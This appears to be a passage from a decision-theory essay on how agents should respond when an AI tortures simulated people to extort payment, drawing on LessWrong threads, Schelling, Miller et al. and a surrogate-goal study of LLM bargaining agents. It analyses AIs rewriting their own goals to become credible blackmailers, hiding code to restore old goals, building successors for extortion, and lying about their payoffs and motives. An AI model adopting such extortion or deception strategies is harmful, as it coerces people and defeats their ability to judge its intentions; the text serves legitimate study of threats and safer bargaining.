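Suppose the indifferent AI can make itself enjoy torture at a cost of 2. It judges the change by its present goals, which attach no value to torture. If the agent pays every AI that enjoys torture, the AI spends 2 on the change and 1 on starting the torture, then collects 10, for a gain of 7. If the agent refuses, the AI tortures its victims to the end and enjoys it, but by its original goals it has lost 3. An AI that foresees the refusal therefore won't change what it enjoys.

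The new taste is genuine, so the AI would go on torturing people even if nobody could pay it to stop, just like the AI that enjoyed torture all along. To treat the two differently, the agent has to distinguish natural enjoyment from acquired enjoyment. Enjoyment is acquired if the AI or its maker chose it because it would bring payment, and natural otherwise. The table compares three policies toward AIs that enjoy torture. Under all three, the agent refuses to pay an AI that is still indifferent to torture.

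| Policy | What the AI gains by changing, by its original goals | Agent's result with an AI that could change | Agent's result with natural enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay all AIs that enjoy torture | +7 | −15 | −15 |
| Refuse them all | −3 | 0 | −100 |
| Pay only for natural enjoyment | −3 | 0 | −15 |

The third policy is best for the agent. The agent can't assume that the AI would find it too expensive to make itself enjoy torture, because the change is profitable if it costs less than 9 at a price of 10, or less than 93 at a price of 94. But if the agent paid everyone, the AI wouldn't change itself, since ordinary blackmail would then earn it 9 instead of 7. Acquiring the enjoyment is a way for the AI to get paid by agents that already refuse blackmail.

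People on LessWrong saw the problem early. The 2010 reply about a decision "a billion years ago" to enjoy something for its value as blackmail material was a warning about it. In the comments on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, the commenter who suggested asking what the other side would do if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives saw that others could abuse this test by becoming sadistic, "so that their threats can look like offers". The commenter answered that these others wouldn't have changed themselves if they hadn't expected the target to respond to incentives. The answer ended with "etc. etc.", presumably because the same move is available one step further back.

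In another discussion, a commenter described two torturers who are identical except in their origins. One evolved that way, through competitive social instincts and a few mutations for psychopathy, and the commenter would bribe him to stop. The other is a copy that an unfriendly AI created or modified to influence people, and the commenter would refuse to deal with it. Making this distinction would in principle require tracing every decision that led to the offer. The commenter thought that too complicated for everyday use and, as a shortcut, proposed treating a deliberately created or self-modified agent roughly as if the original agent were making the demand itself.

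The shortcut works because it has the agent consider what the AI would have done before its tastes changed, when the agent's policy was already influencing it. An AI that already enjoys torture would torture people even if nobody could pay, but without the possibility of payment it would have kept its old tastes and tortured nobody. In Dai's format, an AI with an acquired taste therefore belongs in the first program, where the torture starts only if the AI predicts payment, even though by the time of the offer it behaves like the AI in the second.

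### An AI that rewrites its own goals

An AI would normally have a strong reason not to change what it wants. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would refuse to start wanting thumbtacks instead, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI that has to deal with others may be an exception. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They think bargaining counts against this, since a more intelligent AI would better understand which goals are useful to have.) They build on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an AI might deter an opponent from attacking by adding a desire for costly revenge to its goals and revealing it to the opponent.

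Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its goals. It must expect that changing its goals would better serve its old ones. It must care how others will treat it. And its goals must be at least partly observable, since others can't respond to a change they don't know about.

The indifferent AI meets the first condition if the agent pays everyone who enjoys torture, because 7 is more than 0. It meets the second because it wants the agent's money and can't simply take it. The third is more complicated because an AI that has acquired a taste for torture wants the agent to see the taste but not the change. In most of the paper's examples, the AI is happy for others to see that it has changed. If it makes itself hate breaking promises, for instance, its partners are glad to know and don't mind that it did so for gain. But if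 the agent sees that the AI acquired its taste for torture, it refuses to pay, and the first condition fails.

The paper proposes a less drastic way to make an AI a better blackmailer. A blackmailer wants the victim to believe that the harm will follow if and only if she refuses to pay, but once she has refused, carrying out the threat may not be worth the trouble. An AI could solve this by publicly changing itself so that it wants to keep its word. Its threats would then be believable without looking like offers, because an AI that only wants to keep its word has no reason to hurt anyone it hasn't threatened. A taste for torture would make the threats believable too, but it would also make them look like offers.

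An AI can also strengthen a taste it already has. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them would find it unbearable to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80, though two agents like this would both end up with nothing. Now take an AI whose natural enjoyment of torture is worth 3, facing an agent that would pay it 4 and no more. For 2, it could intensify its enjoyment until it would turn down anything less than 10. If the agent then paid 10, the AI would have gained 8 by its original tastes instead of 4. If the agent still offered only 4, the AI would reject it and continue the torture, which is worth 3 by its original tastes, and after paying for the change it would be left with 1. So the agent should base its price on the natural part of the enjoyment. An AI that predicts this will leave its tastes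 as they are and take the 4. (An AI that changes before it predicts anything is harder to deal with, and belongs with the problem of blackmailers who commit first.)

Changing its own goals is also risky for an AI, so the cost may be well above 2. An AI that comes to love torture might spend the agent's payment on more torture, which would be worthless by its original goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance by each adopting both goals equally. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their mixed goals the extra thumbtacks more than make up for losing every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, after accepting two changes that each looked like an improvement at the time.

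The AI could have protected itself by designing the first change to its goals to rule out any later change that would be a loss by its original goals. It could also have hidden a virus in itself to restore the old goals after a while. The virus would have to work automatically, since the changed AI wouldn't want to change back. If the agent found such a virus in an AI that says it has always loved torture, the agent would have excellent evidence that the AI acquired this enjoyment.

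The target of a threat can also exploit others by changing its own preferences. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it makes itself loathe green paperclips and lets everyone see this. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips. Anyone planning to threaten an AI should therefore also ask how it came to dislike the thing they are threatening to do.

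### Successors, hired sadists and rivals

Instead of changing itself, the indifferent AI can build a successor that enjoys torture. Suppose the successor costs 2 to build and 1 to start, and the agent pays it 10 to stop. If the successor keeps 3 to compensate for the pleasure it gives up and hands over the other 7, its maker gains 4. The successor may be honest and may never have thought about blackmail, but its maker wouldn't have built it if the agent were known to refuse.

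Who benefits from the payment is evidence of why the maker built the successor. If the successor keeps all 10 and doesn't care about its maker's goals, the maker has lost 3, so it probably built the successor for some reason other than getting paid. Refusing to pay wouldn't have prevented that, so the agent should pay.

The economist Thomas Schelling discusses this kind of delegation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). He describes using "thugs and sadists for the collection of extortion" as a common way to make threats believable when the person behind them might be unwilling to carry them out. He notes that it can be rational to choose irrational partners, just as it can be rational to destroy one's own rationality.

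He illustrates the advantage with a small game in which Column moves first and Row second. Column knows that Row will choose the best reply for himself, whatever Column does, so Column makes the move that suits Column, and Row gets 1. If Row instead irrevocably hands the second move to a third party who prefers one particular reply whatever Column does, Column does best by making the move Row wants. Row then gets 5 and keeps 3 after giving the third party 2.

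Schelling's sadists are a problem for the policy of paying only for natural enjoyment. A hired sadist may have loved cruelty long before anyone offered him a job. Suppose the indifferent AI finds a second AI that has always enjoyed torture but has no computing power, and lends it some in return for a share of the payment. The second AI's enjoyment is natural, but the agent should still refuse to pay, because without the prospect of payment that AI would have had nobody to torture. The agent therefore has to ask where the victims and the computing power came from, as well as how the AI came to enjoy torture.

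Delegation also works when the delegate isn't a sadist. Schelling notes that a firm which sends a collecting agency after its debtors makes itself unavailable to hear their pleas or threats. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of customer service staff whose job is to send angry customers away with nothing and never escalate the call. If a customer concludes that arguing is useless because the person on the phone can't help, they have overlooked whoever wrote the rules.

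Blackmail can be harder to spot when every exchange along the way benefits both sides. A commenter on Armstrong's story of the Baron and the Countess described a plot from the TV series *24*. The president's ex-wife has evidence of a cover-up that would ruin him. She can't credibly threaten to reveal it, because she would be in far worse trouble than he would. So she sells it to his election opponent, who tells the president to withdraw from the race or see it published. The opponent's threat is credible because publication would help him win. If the president withdraws, the opponent no longer needs to publish, and the ex-wife is safe.

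Another commenter argued that a president who follows TDT, and is known to, would refuse to withdraw. The opponent would still gladly buy the evidence and publish it for his own reasons, and in that respect he resembles an AI with a natural taste for torture. But the ex-wife would foresee publication and prison, so she wouldn't sell. The refusal wouldn't change what the opponent wants to do, but it would remove her reason for the sale that lets him make the demand. If he had found the evidence by accident, refusing would not have kept it from him, and the president would have to decide whether the secret was worth more to him than the office.

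Berman's case of the firm that bought the love letters is the opposite, because the mistress would have told the wife herself if nobody had bought them. In both cases, the victim has to work out what the previous owner would have done without a buyer.

A blackmailer can also pose as a rescuer. One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* imagined him saying that he has just discovered someone else's plan to hurt you and could prevent it, but that doing so would be expensive and he has other uses for his money. The commenter added that such people sometimes fool themselves. It may then be best to stop treating them as a single agent, because one part arranged the danger and another sincerely offers to help. The same applies to an AI that acquired a taste for torture and then deleted its memory of the reason, so its sincerity is no reason to pay it.

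Some rescuers are independent of whoever created the danger. Two commenters discussed an honest rescuer that offers, for a price, to save thousands of people from a deathtrap that another agent built. One would refuse to pay if the rescuer and the builder had similar values. If both want paperclips, a payment of 10 to the rescuer is as good for the builder as a payment to itself, so a builder who spent 1 on the trap comes out 9 ahead. The other, who would bribe the evolved torturer, thought shared values weren't enough reason to refuse and that the decision should depend on the rescuer's origin. But a rescuer with an innocent origin might pass by regularly, and a builder with the same values might set traps because it expects the rescuer to be paid. The agent being asked to pay should then refuse, since its payments are the reason for the traps. If the builder had never expected a rescuer,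 the agent should pay, even if the rescuer and builder have identical values. The commenters eventually agreed that they were applying the same rule to slightly different situations.

### Natural and artificial boulders

A later exchange on LessWrong, under Mikhail Samin's post recommending sometimes rejecting unfair splits, considered the extreme case, in which there is no other mind. Samin had advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it the same way as a person making the threat. A commenter objected that you swerve if a boulder rolls toward your car, and that you would also swerve for an animal too stupid to have predicted your reaction. In that case, agents have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders.

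One reply distinguished cases where somebody benefits from your giving in from cases where nobody does. On this view, an agent that turns itself into a rock for a single encounter but collects the proceeds afterwards is still an agent, and if an agent sends a rock, you are dealing with the sender. Samin answered that agents following UDT or FDT swerve for natural boulders, but not for boulders that someone created to influence them. These agents also pay their rent, because a landlord who evicts them wants the home for another tenant and hasn't changed his own preferences to make eviction look attractive.

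Samin went further and said that it doesn't matter whom the boulder's creator had in mind. If someone becomes a boulder because some of the agents they might meet would swerve, logical decision theorists don't swerve.

This seems too strong. Suppose the indifferent AI must decide whether to acquire a taste for torture before it knows which agent it will meet. Changing and then torturing lowers its utility by 3 in total, and a payment raises it by 10, so it will change if more than 30% of the agents it might meet would pay. If 40% would pay regardless of what our agent does, the AI will change even if our agent would refuse. Our agent then faces an AI that really enjoys torture, and ends up at −100 by refusing instead of −15 by paying.

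Samin's rule is right if enough other agents decide the same way as ours. Suppose 25% would always pay, and another 15%, including our agent, all reason alike. The AI makes the change if it can expect payment from 40%, but not if this group refuses and only 25% would pay. Each member should therefore refuse, because the rest of the group will decide as it does. The AI has the same purpose in both examples, so its purpose can't determine whether the agent should pay.

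### How far back should the agent look?

If an acquired taste counts as a demand by whoever acquired it, the agent may have to investigate that party's history too. For example, the AI's maker may have built it for extortion only because the maker was itself built to love extortion. The 2010 commenter who said the test reaches into the arbitrary past mentioned no limit.

The agent needs to trace the origin of the AI's taste for torture only as far back as its own policy could have made a difference, however long ago that was. If someone a billion years ago predicted what agents like this one would do, and instilled the taste for that reason, refusing to pay still counts against that decision. If nobody could have predicted anything about such agents, the decision would have been the same whatever the agent's policy, and the agent can treat the result as it would a natural event such as a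 supernova.

Even if an AI acquired its taste for torture in order to extort, that choice may have had nothing to do with the agent's policy. An AI might have acquired the taste long ago to extort payment from a neighboring civilization that has since died out. It now meets our agent by chance and starts torturing people because it enjoys it. The AI chose the taste with its neighbors in mind, so unless they reasoned as our agent does, our agent's refusal couldn't have discouraged it, and the agent should pay.

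A commenter on Armstrong's account of the blackmailed Countess proposed a rule with a similar structure. Under it, the Countess should refuse anyone who would leave her alone if she were firmly committed to refusing. She should give in to those who would blackmail her regardless, unless they became that way because of this exception. The commenter summarized the rule as giving in only to irrational blackmailers whom nobody had deliberately made irrational.

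The argument about tastes also applies to stubbornness. Suppose an AI gets nothing from torture but has a fault that makes it start torturing and continue unless paid, even when it predicts a refusal. When refused, it ends up at −1 and learns nothing. The agent can't deter it and loses less by paying. If another AI introduced the fault because stubborn blackmailers get paid, the agent should refuse, provided that the other AI would have foreseen the refusal.

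In practice the agent will often run out of evidence and have to stop earlier. The commenter's shortcut, which is to look past any deliberate creation or modification to whoever was responsible for it, will probably catch most attempts. It will fail in cases like that of the extinct neighbors, where there was a scheme but the agent's policy had no part in it.

### The photographer and selection without intent

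Tastes can also spread because they are profitable, without anyone choosing them for that reason. A commenter on Armstrong's post about extortion and trade gave the example of a photographer who takes a picture of an adulterous couple and sells it to them for a high price. This is plain blackmail if he went looking for them, but if they happened to be in the background of a picture of something else, he seems to be doing them a favor by suppressing it for a reasonable fee. He might also spend his time where lovers often meet, to earn extra cash. Or he might have no such plan, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, so only those who work in these places are left.

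Even if the photographer came across the couple by chance, he is blackmailing them if he has no use for the picture and threatens to publish it only because they might pay. If he would have published it anyway, they should pay him as long as secrecy is worth the fee.

The photographer who goes to these places for the money is harder to deter than a blackmailer with a single target, because he chooses his spot before he knows whom he will meet. One couple's reputation for refusing won't keep him away, but a general habit of refusing would. The last case works the same way, but more slowly. If couples never paid, these photographers would go out of business too, and fewer couples would be photographed. This would happen even if no photographer intended or predicted anything.

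One reply defined extortion as spending resources to gain a better bargaining position at someone else's expense. That covers the photographer who goes to the spot on purpose. The surviving photographers spend just as much time there and harm couples just as much, but they aren't trying to improve their bargaining position, so the definition doesn't settle whether they are extorting anyone.

Suppose an AI develops a taste for torture through a random error. It tortures a new group of people each year, and it can keep running only if agents pay it. Paying leaves the agent 15 worse off each year for as long as the AI lasts. Refusing leaves the agent 100 worse off in the first year, after which the AI shuts down. Refusing is therefore better for the agent if the AI would otherwise have lasted at least seven years, since seven payments total 105. If each payment also lets an AI copy itself, so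 that the number of torturers doubles every year, the payments total 105 after only three years.

This AI came to enjoy torture naturally, but the agent may still do better to refuse to pay. The reason is different from the one for refusing an AI that changed its tastes. Refusing can't prevent the torture of the first year's group, who suffer so that later groups won't. If the agent expects to meet only one such AI, and only once, it should pay.

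Selection among AIs could be severe. Miller and colleagues consider an environment in which many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, none cooperate to limit the competition, and being slightly less competitive is fatal. Any AI that kept much of its original goals would lose to one that had replaced them with goals that influence others more effectively. The survivors might end up with nearly the same goals, whatever they started with. If agents in such a world paid everyone who enjoyed torture, enjoying torture could become necessary for an AI to survive.

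Selection also complicates the case of the evolved torturer whom the commenter was willing to bribe. Competitive social instincts may well have evolved partly because threatening people made them give way, which would make the torturer's cruelty a product of past payments. It would be a mistake to refuse him for that reason, as the strictest reading of the rule requires, because nothing the commenter does now could have influenced human evolution.

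A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* gave an even clearer example, the poison arrow frog. Its poison presumably takes at least a little energy to produce, and does nothing for the frog except harm animals that try to eat it. In effect, evolution has produced a threat. But a bird that ate the frog on the principle of never giving in to threats would die, and the frogs would be just as poisonous. The poison exists because of how predators respond to it, but that isn't enough to make defiance worthwhile for this bird.

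### Can two identical AIs get different answers?

Suppose the agent receives the same offer from two AIs that are now identical. One has always enjoyed torture, and the other came to enjoy it in order to get paid. They will do the same things in the future, and their victims suffer equally. It seems arbitrary to rescue one AI's victims and abandon the other's because of something that happened before any of the victims existed.

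The agent can give different answers only if it has some evidence of the AIs' histories, such as a record that someone else kept.

If the agent has that evidence, it can rationally use it. A buyer can reasonably turn down a bicycle that a thief stole in order to sell, even if it is identical to one that wasn't stolen, because a habit of buying stolen bicycles would lead to more thefts. Similarly, the agent can refuse to pay a successor that was built to enjoy torture without believing that its taste is worse than that of an AI that came to enjoy torture by accident. The successor had no more choice about its tastes than the other AI did.

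If the AI predicts the agent perfectly, the agent never has to leave anyone to be tortured on these grounds. An AI that foresees the refusal doesn't acquire a taste for torture, so the agent meets only torturers it is willing to pay. If the agent does meet an AI that acquired the taste, the AI made a mistake or was targeting someone else.

When that happens, refusing is harder to defend than it was with the indifferent AI, which got nothing out of continuing, so one could hope it would stop. The changed AI wants to continue, and will. Refusal doesn't disappoint it much either, because it still gets 3 from the torture. The outcome is a loss of 3 only by its original goals, which it may no longer have, so there may be nobody left who regrets the decision to change. Deterrence doesn't require regret afterwards, because the AI weighed the loss before it changed, when it still had those goals.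 But someone who already thought it irrational to let people suffer for the sake of a failed deterrent will find this case worse.

Three AIs that enjoy torture could be identical now but have different histories. One has always enjoyed it, one came to enjoy it because it expected payment from neighbors that are now extinct, and one came to enjoy it because it expected agents like this one to pay. The agent should pay the first two and refuse the third, because the AIs differ in how much the agent's answer could have influenced their tastes. Inspecting the AIs as they are now may not reveal that difference.

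## What if the motive is unknown or the AI has misjudged you?

If the AI predicts perfectly, an agent that refuses blackmail never faces any. The commenter who invented the torture case in 2010 also asked what happens when the AI gets it wrong. It might mistakenly think the agent doesn't use TDT or UDT and will pay. Or it might think the agent probably does use one of them, but that blackmail is worth a try anyway. In both cases, the torture has started and the AI demands a payment of 10 to stop it.

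The indifferent AI gains 9 if the agent pays and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it will try blackmail unless it is more than 90% sure the agent will refuse.

### When refusing still wins

Suppose the AI blackmails payers with probability 0.9 and refusers with probability *q*. A payer loses 15 nine times out of ten, or 13.5 on average. A refuser loses 100*q* on average, so refusing is better when *q* is below 0.135.

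Refusing is better if the AI blackmails refusers less than 15% as often as payers, because the agent loses 15% as much by giving in to blackmail as by holding out. In Mechanical Blackmail, Fiona would lose only a thousandth as much by giving in as by holding out, so her limit was about 0.1%. Refusing is easier to justify when the AI demands more. If it asks for 94, a payer ends up at −99, and refusing is better if the AI blackmails refusers less than about 89% as often as payers.

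Even a fairly accurate AI may blackmail everyone. Suppose half the agents it meets would pay, and it correctly identifies 87% of payers and 87% of refusers. If it blackmailed only the agents it expected to pay, refusing would be slightly better, with an average loss of 13 against 13.05. But 13% of the agents it expects to refuse would in fact pay, which makes them worth blackmailing too. One agent's refusal then wouldn't prevent the blackmail, so that agent should pay. At 91% accuracy, only 9% of the expected refusers would pay, so the AI doesn't blackmail them. Refusing is then better, with an average loss of 9 against 13.65.

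These averages don't show what happens to the unlucky refusers. If *q* is 0.05, one refuser in twenty has to watch the torture run to its end. Schwarz calls refusal insane in a case of this kind. His blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim could escape ruin by paying $1 and knows she will never face such a situation again. The defense that a refuser could never have received the demand doesn't work here, because some refusers do receive it.

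Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. Fiona refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly. If she made an exception for mistakes, she would be an agent who pays, because anyone who blackmails a refuser has made a mistake or lost a gamble. Schwarz still thinks she should pay, though he concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

### Ignoring the AI or retaliating

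The reply in 2010 was that the agent could ignore the AI (refuse and do nothing else) or retaliate spitefully. The original dilemma rules out retaliation, but it's easy to add.

If the agent could make the AI lose a further 10, the AI would stand to gain 9 or lose 11, and would have to be more than 55% sure of payment before trying. That would deter many AIs that were gambling on being paid, but not one that was wrongly certain the agent would pay.

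Retaliation doesn't help the people the AI is already torturing, and it may harm the agent too. If retaliating leaves the agent 20 worse off, each mistaken attempt leaves it 120 worse off instead of 100, so a policy of retaliating is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a sixth of the attempts. A CDT agent wouldn't retaliate after the event unless doing so brought some later benefit, and an AI that understood this would not be deterred.

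One commenter in the thread liked the idea of adding "altruistic punishment" to TDT and UDT, meaning punishing wrongdoers at a personal loss for the benefit of others. Another answered that this was unnecessary, because a timeless theory should already recommend punishment when it is the right thing to do. The reply was that the theory shouldn't favor punishment over other responses in advance. That seems right, since whether to retaliate in the example depends on how much is lost by retaliating and how many attempts it prevents.

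Schwarz suggests that an agent could also be made to refuse by changing what it wants instead of its decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with a blackmailer than submit. In the torture case, its pride would have to be worth more than 85, which is a lot for someone who cares about a billion tortured people. It would also have to feel this pride only toward blackmailers. If it minded giving in to every torturer equally, it would also refuse to pay an AI that was never going to stop without payment, and would end up at −100.

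The commenter who raised the problem suggested instead that the agent follow a more conventional decision theory once in 10,000 cases. Otherwise, if the agent misreads the AI's motive and the AI misreads the agent, they may get stuck in a bad outcome that neither can see how to improve. The suggestion is safe, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of payment improves the AI's average result from blackmail only from −1 to −0.999. But it's also nearly useless, because an agent that wrongly refused AIs with a natural taste for torture would meet 10,000 of them, on average, before it paid one.

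### When the agent can't see where the taste came from

The agent may be able to tell that an AI enjoys torture but not how the AI came to enjoy it. The agent then can't pay only the AIs that enjoy it naturally, and a policy of paying every AI that enjoys torture gives indifferent AIs a reason to start enjoying it.

Suppose 1 AI in 100 naturally enjoys torture. If the agent always refuses to pay, only that AI tortures anybody, and the agent loses 100 per hundred AIs. If the agent always pays, and *k* more AIs in every hundred come to enjoy torture as a result, it loses 15 × (1 + *k*). Paying is better only if *k* is below about 5.7.

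The threshold is 15%, as in the case of mistakes. Paying is better if more than 15% of the torturers who turn up under a policy of paying would have tortured people anyway. The rarity of these natural torturers doesn't matter in itself. If there were 10 in 100 instead of 1, the agent could tolerate about 57 others acquiring a taste for torture instead of 5.7.

The agent can easily misjudge this percentage, because its experience reflects the policy it has followed so far. An agent that has always refused will meet mostly natural torturers, since other AIs had no reason to change. It might conclude that acquired enjoyment is rare and that paying is safe, but paying would give other AIs a reason to acquire it. In the running example, an AI gains a net 7 by acquiring the taste, so all 99 would do it if they could, and the agent would lose 1,500 for every hundred AIs instead of 100. Paying everyone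 is sensible only if few AIs can change their tastes, or if they would lose more by changing than the 9 they could gain.

### Paying some of the time

A third option is to pay with a probability too low to make blackmail worthwhile. The idea grew out of Yudkowsky's work on bargaining. His 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would have with a fair one. Suppose two players can get 12 each from a fair deal, or 8 each if they don't agree. A player can safely accept 10 while the other gets 11, because the other would have done better with the fair deal, but shouldn't accept 9 while the other gets 14, because that rewards demanding more.

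If there is no deal like this to accept, a player can get the same effect by accepting the unfair one only some of the time. Yudkowsky (2016) proposes this solution in *Ultimatum Game*, where he calculates that a responder who accepts $4 out of $10 with a probability of 83% averages $3.32, whereas she would get nothing by always refusing. The probability falls for worse offers, to just under 5/7 for $3 and just under 5/9 for $1. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a 2024 blog post about voting for a worse candidate to punish a better one, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the goal is to keep losses small when people honestly disagree about what is fair, not to punish greed.

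Samin extends the method to threats, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, they each get 0, and if neither does, they each get −100. Samin treats 2 each as the fair result, since that is their average if they toss a coin to decide who swerves. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin recommends swerving 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than the 2 he would average with the coin. The other driver averages −3.97, which is much better than the −100 he would get by never swerving.

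The highest safe probability of giving in depends on how the threatener's results compare with the fair outcome, which for blackmail is that nobody tortures anyone and nobody pays. If the threatener gains *G* relative to that outcome when the other side gives in and loses *L* when it refuses, making the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of giving in is above *L* / (*L* + *G*).

| Case | Threatener's gain if the other side gives in | Threatener's loss if it refuses | Give in less often than |
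|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 |
| Driver who won't swerve | 3 | 102 | 102/105 (about 97%) |
| Indifferent AI that blackmails | 9 | 1 | 1/10 |
| AI that spends 2 to acquire a taste for torture | 7 | 3 | 3/10 |

The driver risks his life for a small gain, so the other driver can give in almost every time without making the threat worth making. The indifferent AI risks almost nothing, so its threat becomes worth making if the agent pays more than very rarely.

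The method therefore does little for the simulated people. If the indifferent AI has started the torture by mistake, an agent that pays just under one time in ten averages about −91.5 instead of −100. If the AI enjoys torture but the agent can't tell that this is its motive, the agent can pay just under three times in ten, for an average of about −74.5. If it had known the motive, it could have paid every time and got −15. Instead, the torture runs to its end about seven times in ten, even though the AI would have accepted the money.

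Still, it is better than refusing everyone. If 1 AI in 100 is a natural torturer, the agent loses about 74.5 per hundred AIs instead of 100. Paying everyone also becomes harder to justify, because it is now the best policy only if fewer than about 4 in 100 AIs would acquire a taste for torture because of that policy.

Weak evidence about the AI's origin would help much more than rolling a die. Suppose a test passes 80% of natural torturers and 20% of AIs that acquired the taste for torture. If the agent pays every AI that passes, an indifferent AI would lose 1 on average by changing its tastes, so it wouldn't change them. The agent averages −32 with natural torturers, less than half of what it loses by rolling a die. The test can be quite poor, as long as it passes fewer than 30% of the AIs that acquired the taste and they don't learn how to fool it.

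### Ways the method can fail

The agent has to pay somewhat less often than the limit of 1/10, because at exactly 1/10 the indifferent AI neither gains nor loses by blackmail. A commenter on the 2013 post imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for others when their own payoff is the same either way, and a pirate would go ahead with the torture. The AI might also overestimate the agent's willingness to pay. Paying just under a tenth of the time reduces the loss from each mistaken attempt by 8.5%, so the agent is worse off if paying makes such attempts even 10% more common.

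The AI must also be unable to predict the die. In discussing a different problem, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a truly random coin from a pseudorandom source, which looks random to the agent but not to a perfect predictor. If the AI could foresee the roll, it would torture people only when the agent was going to pay. The agent would then average about −1.5, compared with 0 if it always refused.

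Several commenters on Samin's post worried about bargainers who come back with another offer. An AI could repeat its demand until the agent rolled a result that meant paying. With a one-in-ten chance each time, it would probably be paid by the seventh attempt. The agent should therefore roll once for the whole encounter and keep to the result, even if the AI repeats its demand.

Other agents can also make the method fail. Yudkowsky gives the example of a player who accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, so that proposers who make them average $4.90. If more than 1 in 14 players are "doves" who accept 90% of the time, proposers who can't tell the players apart do better by offering $3 to everyone. The torture case is even more sensitive. If most agents pay 9% of the time, the indifferent AI will find blackmail profitable once more than 1 agent in 91 always pays. The others could compensate by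 paying less often, but if more than a tenth of agents always pay, an AI that can't tell them apart will still find blackmail profitable even if everyone else always refuses.

All these calculations require the agent to know what the outcomes are worth to the AI, which has good reason to lie. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to the AI, but the AI convinces the agent that it is worth only 5. The agent will then think it can safely pay almost 1/5 of the time, and the AI will gain about 1 on average from each attempt. Samin advises anyone who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse. An agent with partial information can give in with a probability low enough to be safe whatever the truth is, but in the torture case that may hardly differ from refusing.

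The AI will want to lie about its motive as well. Yudkowsky says that if a robot's designer has programmed it to reject any offer below $9, one should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. But he wouldn't turn down a harvest because the field had yielded an "unfair" amount of grain. Experiments suggest that people make a similar distinction. In one set of results he cites, responders accepted only 27% of $2 offers, but people are far more likely to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more. An AI that acquired a taste for torture to extract payment would therefore want the agent to believe that it had no such motive. If the agent believes this, the AI's chance of payment rises from under 3/10 to certainty.

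With natural torturers, the two sides also need to agree roughly on a fair price. The AI would accept anything above 3. If it asks for 10 and the agent thinks 9 is fair, the agent can pay almost 6/7 of the time and averages about −27. If the agent thinks 4 is fair, it can pay less than 1/7 of the time and averages about −88. Each side measures utility on its own scale, so there is no obvious way to settle which price is fair. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a fair solution and covers only what to do once one has it. By his own account, nobody had derived his answer to the ultimatum game from first principles as of 2024.

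### Giving the AI something else to threaten

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) examines a way for people who let an AI bargain on their behalf to make failed threats less harmful, without estimating anyone's bargaining position. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI to mind the rival burning $100 as much as it would mind the advertisements. This is a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what Bob cares about. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If Bob's AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

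In the torture case, the agent could appoint a representative that minds a billion empty simulations as much as a billion tortured people. An indifferent AI that misjudged the representative would then waste its computing power on empty simulations without hurting anybody. But the AI has to believe that the representative really minds them, and it needs some reason to choose empty simulations when torture would work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the representative slightly less likely to give in to threats of torture.

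They tested whether language models could respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). A three-step procedure worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects. The model checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, translates any such threat into the corresponding ordinary one, and responds to the translation. The last step uses a fresh prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Otherwise, the model might refuse to give in because the threat was harmless, and the rival would go back to threatening Bob.

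Surrogate goals don't help with an AI that enjoys torture. Empty simulations would give it no pleasure, so it would torture people anyway, and the agent would still have to decide whether to pay it to stop.

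## Can a blackmailer win by committing first?

Refusing to pay deters an AI that acts on its prediction of the agent's response, but not one that has committed to torturing people until the agent pays, whatever it predicts. If the indifferent AI has made this commitment and the agent can't undo it, the agent gets −15 by paying and −100 by refusing. Paying then looks like the obvious choice, and the AI gets 9 from an agent that would have refused an ordinary blackmailer.

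### The Baron's four tactics

*The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong's write-up of Yudkowsky's workshop model, describes how a blackmailer could win by committing first. In Armstrong's numerical version of the story, the blackmailer is Baron Chastity, the Countess's lover. If he reveals the affair, they each lose 100. If she pays him, she loses 10 and he gains 10.

The Baron has four tactics, each fixing what he will do if the Countess pays and if she doesn't. She can only pay or not pay. She treats his tactic as a fact she can't influence and chooses the reply that is best for her.

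| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Keep quiet | Reveal | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Not-a-word | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Keep quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |

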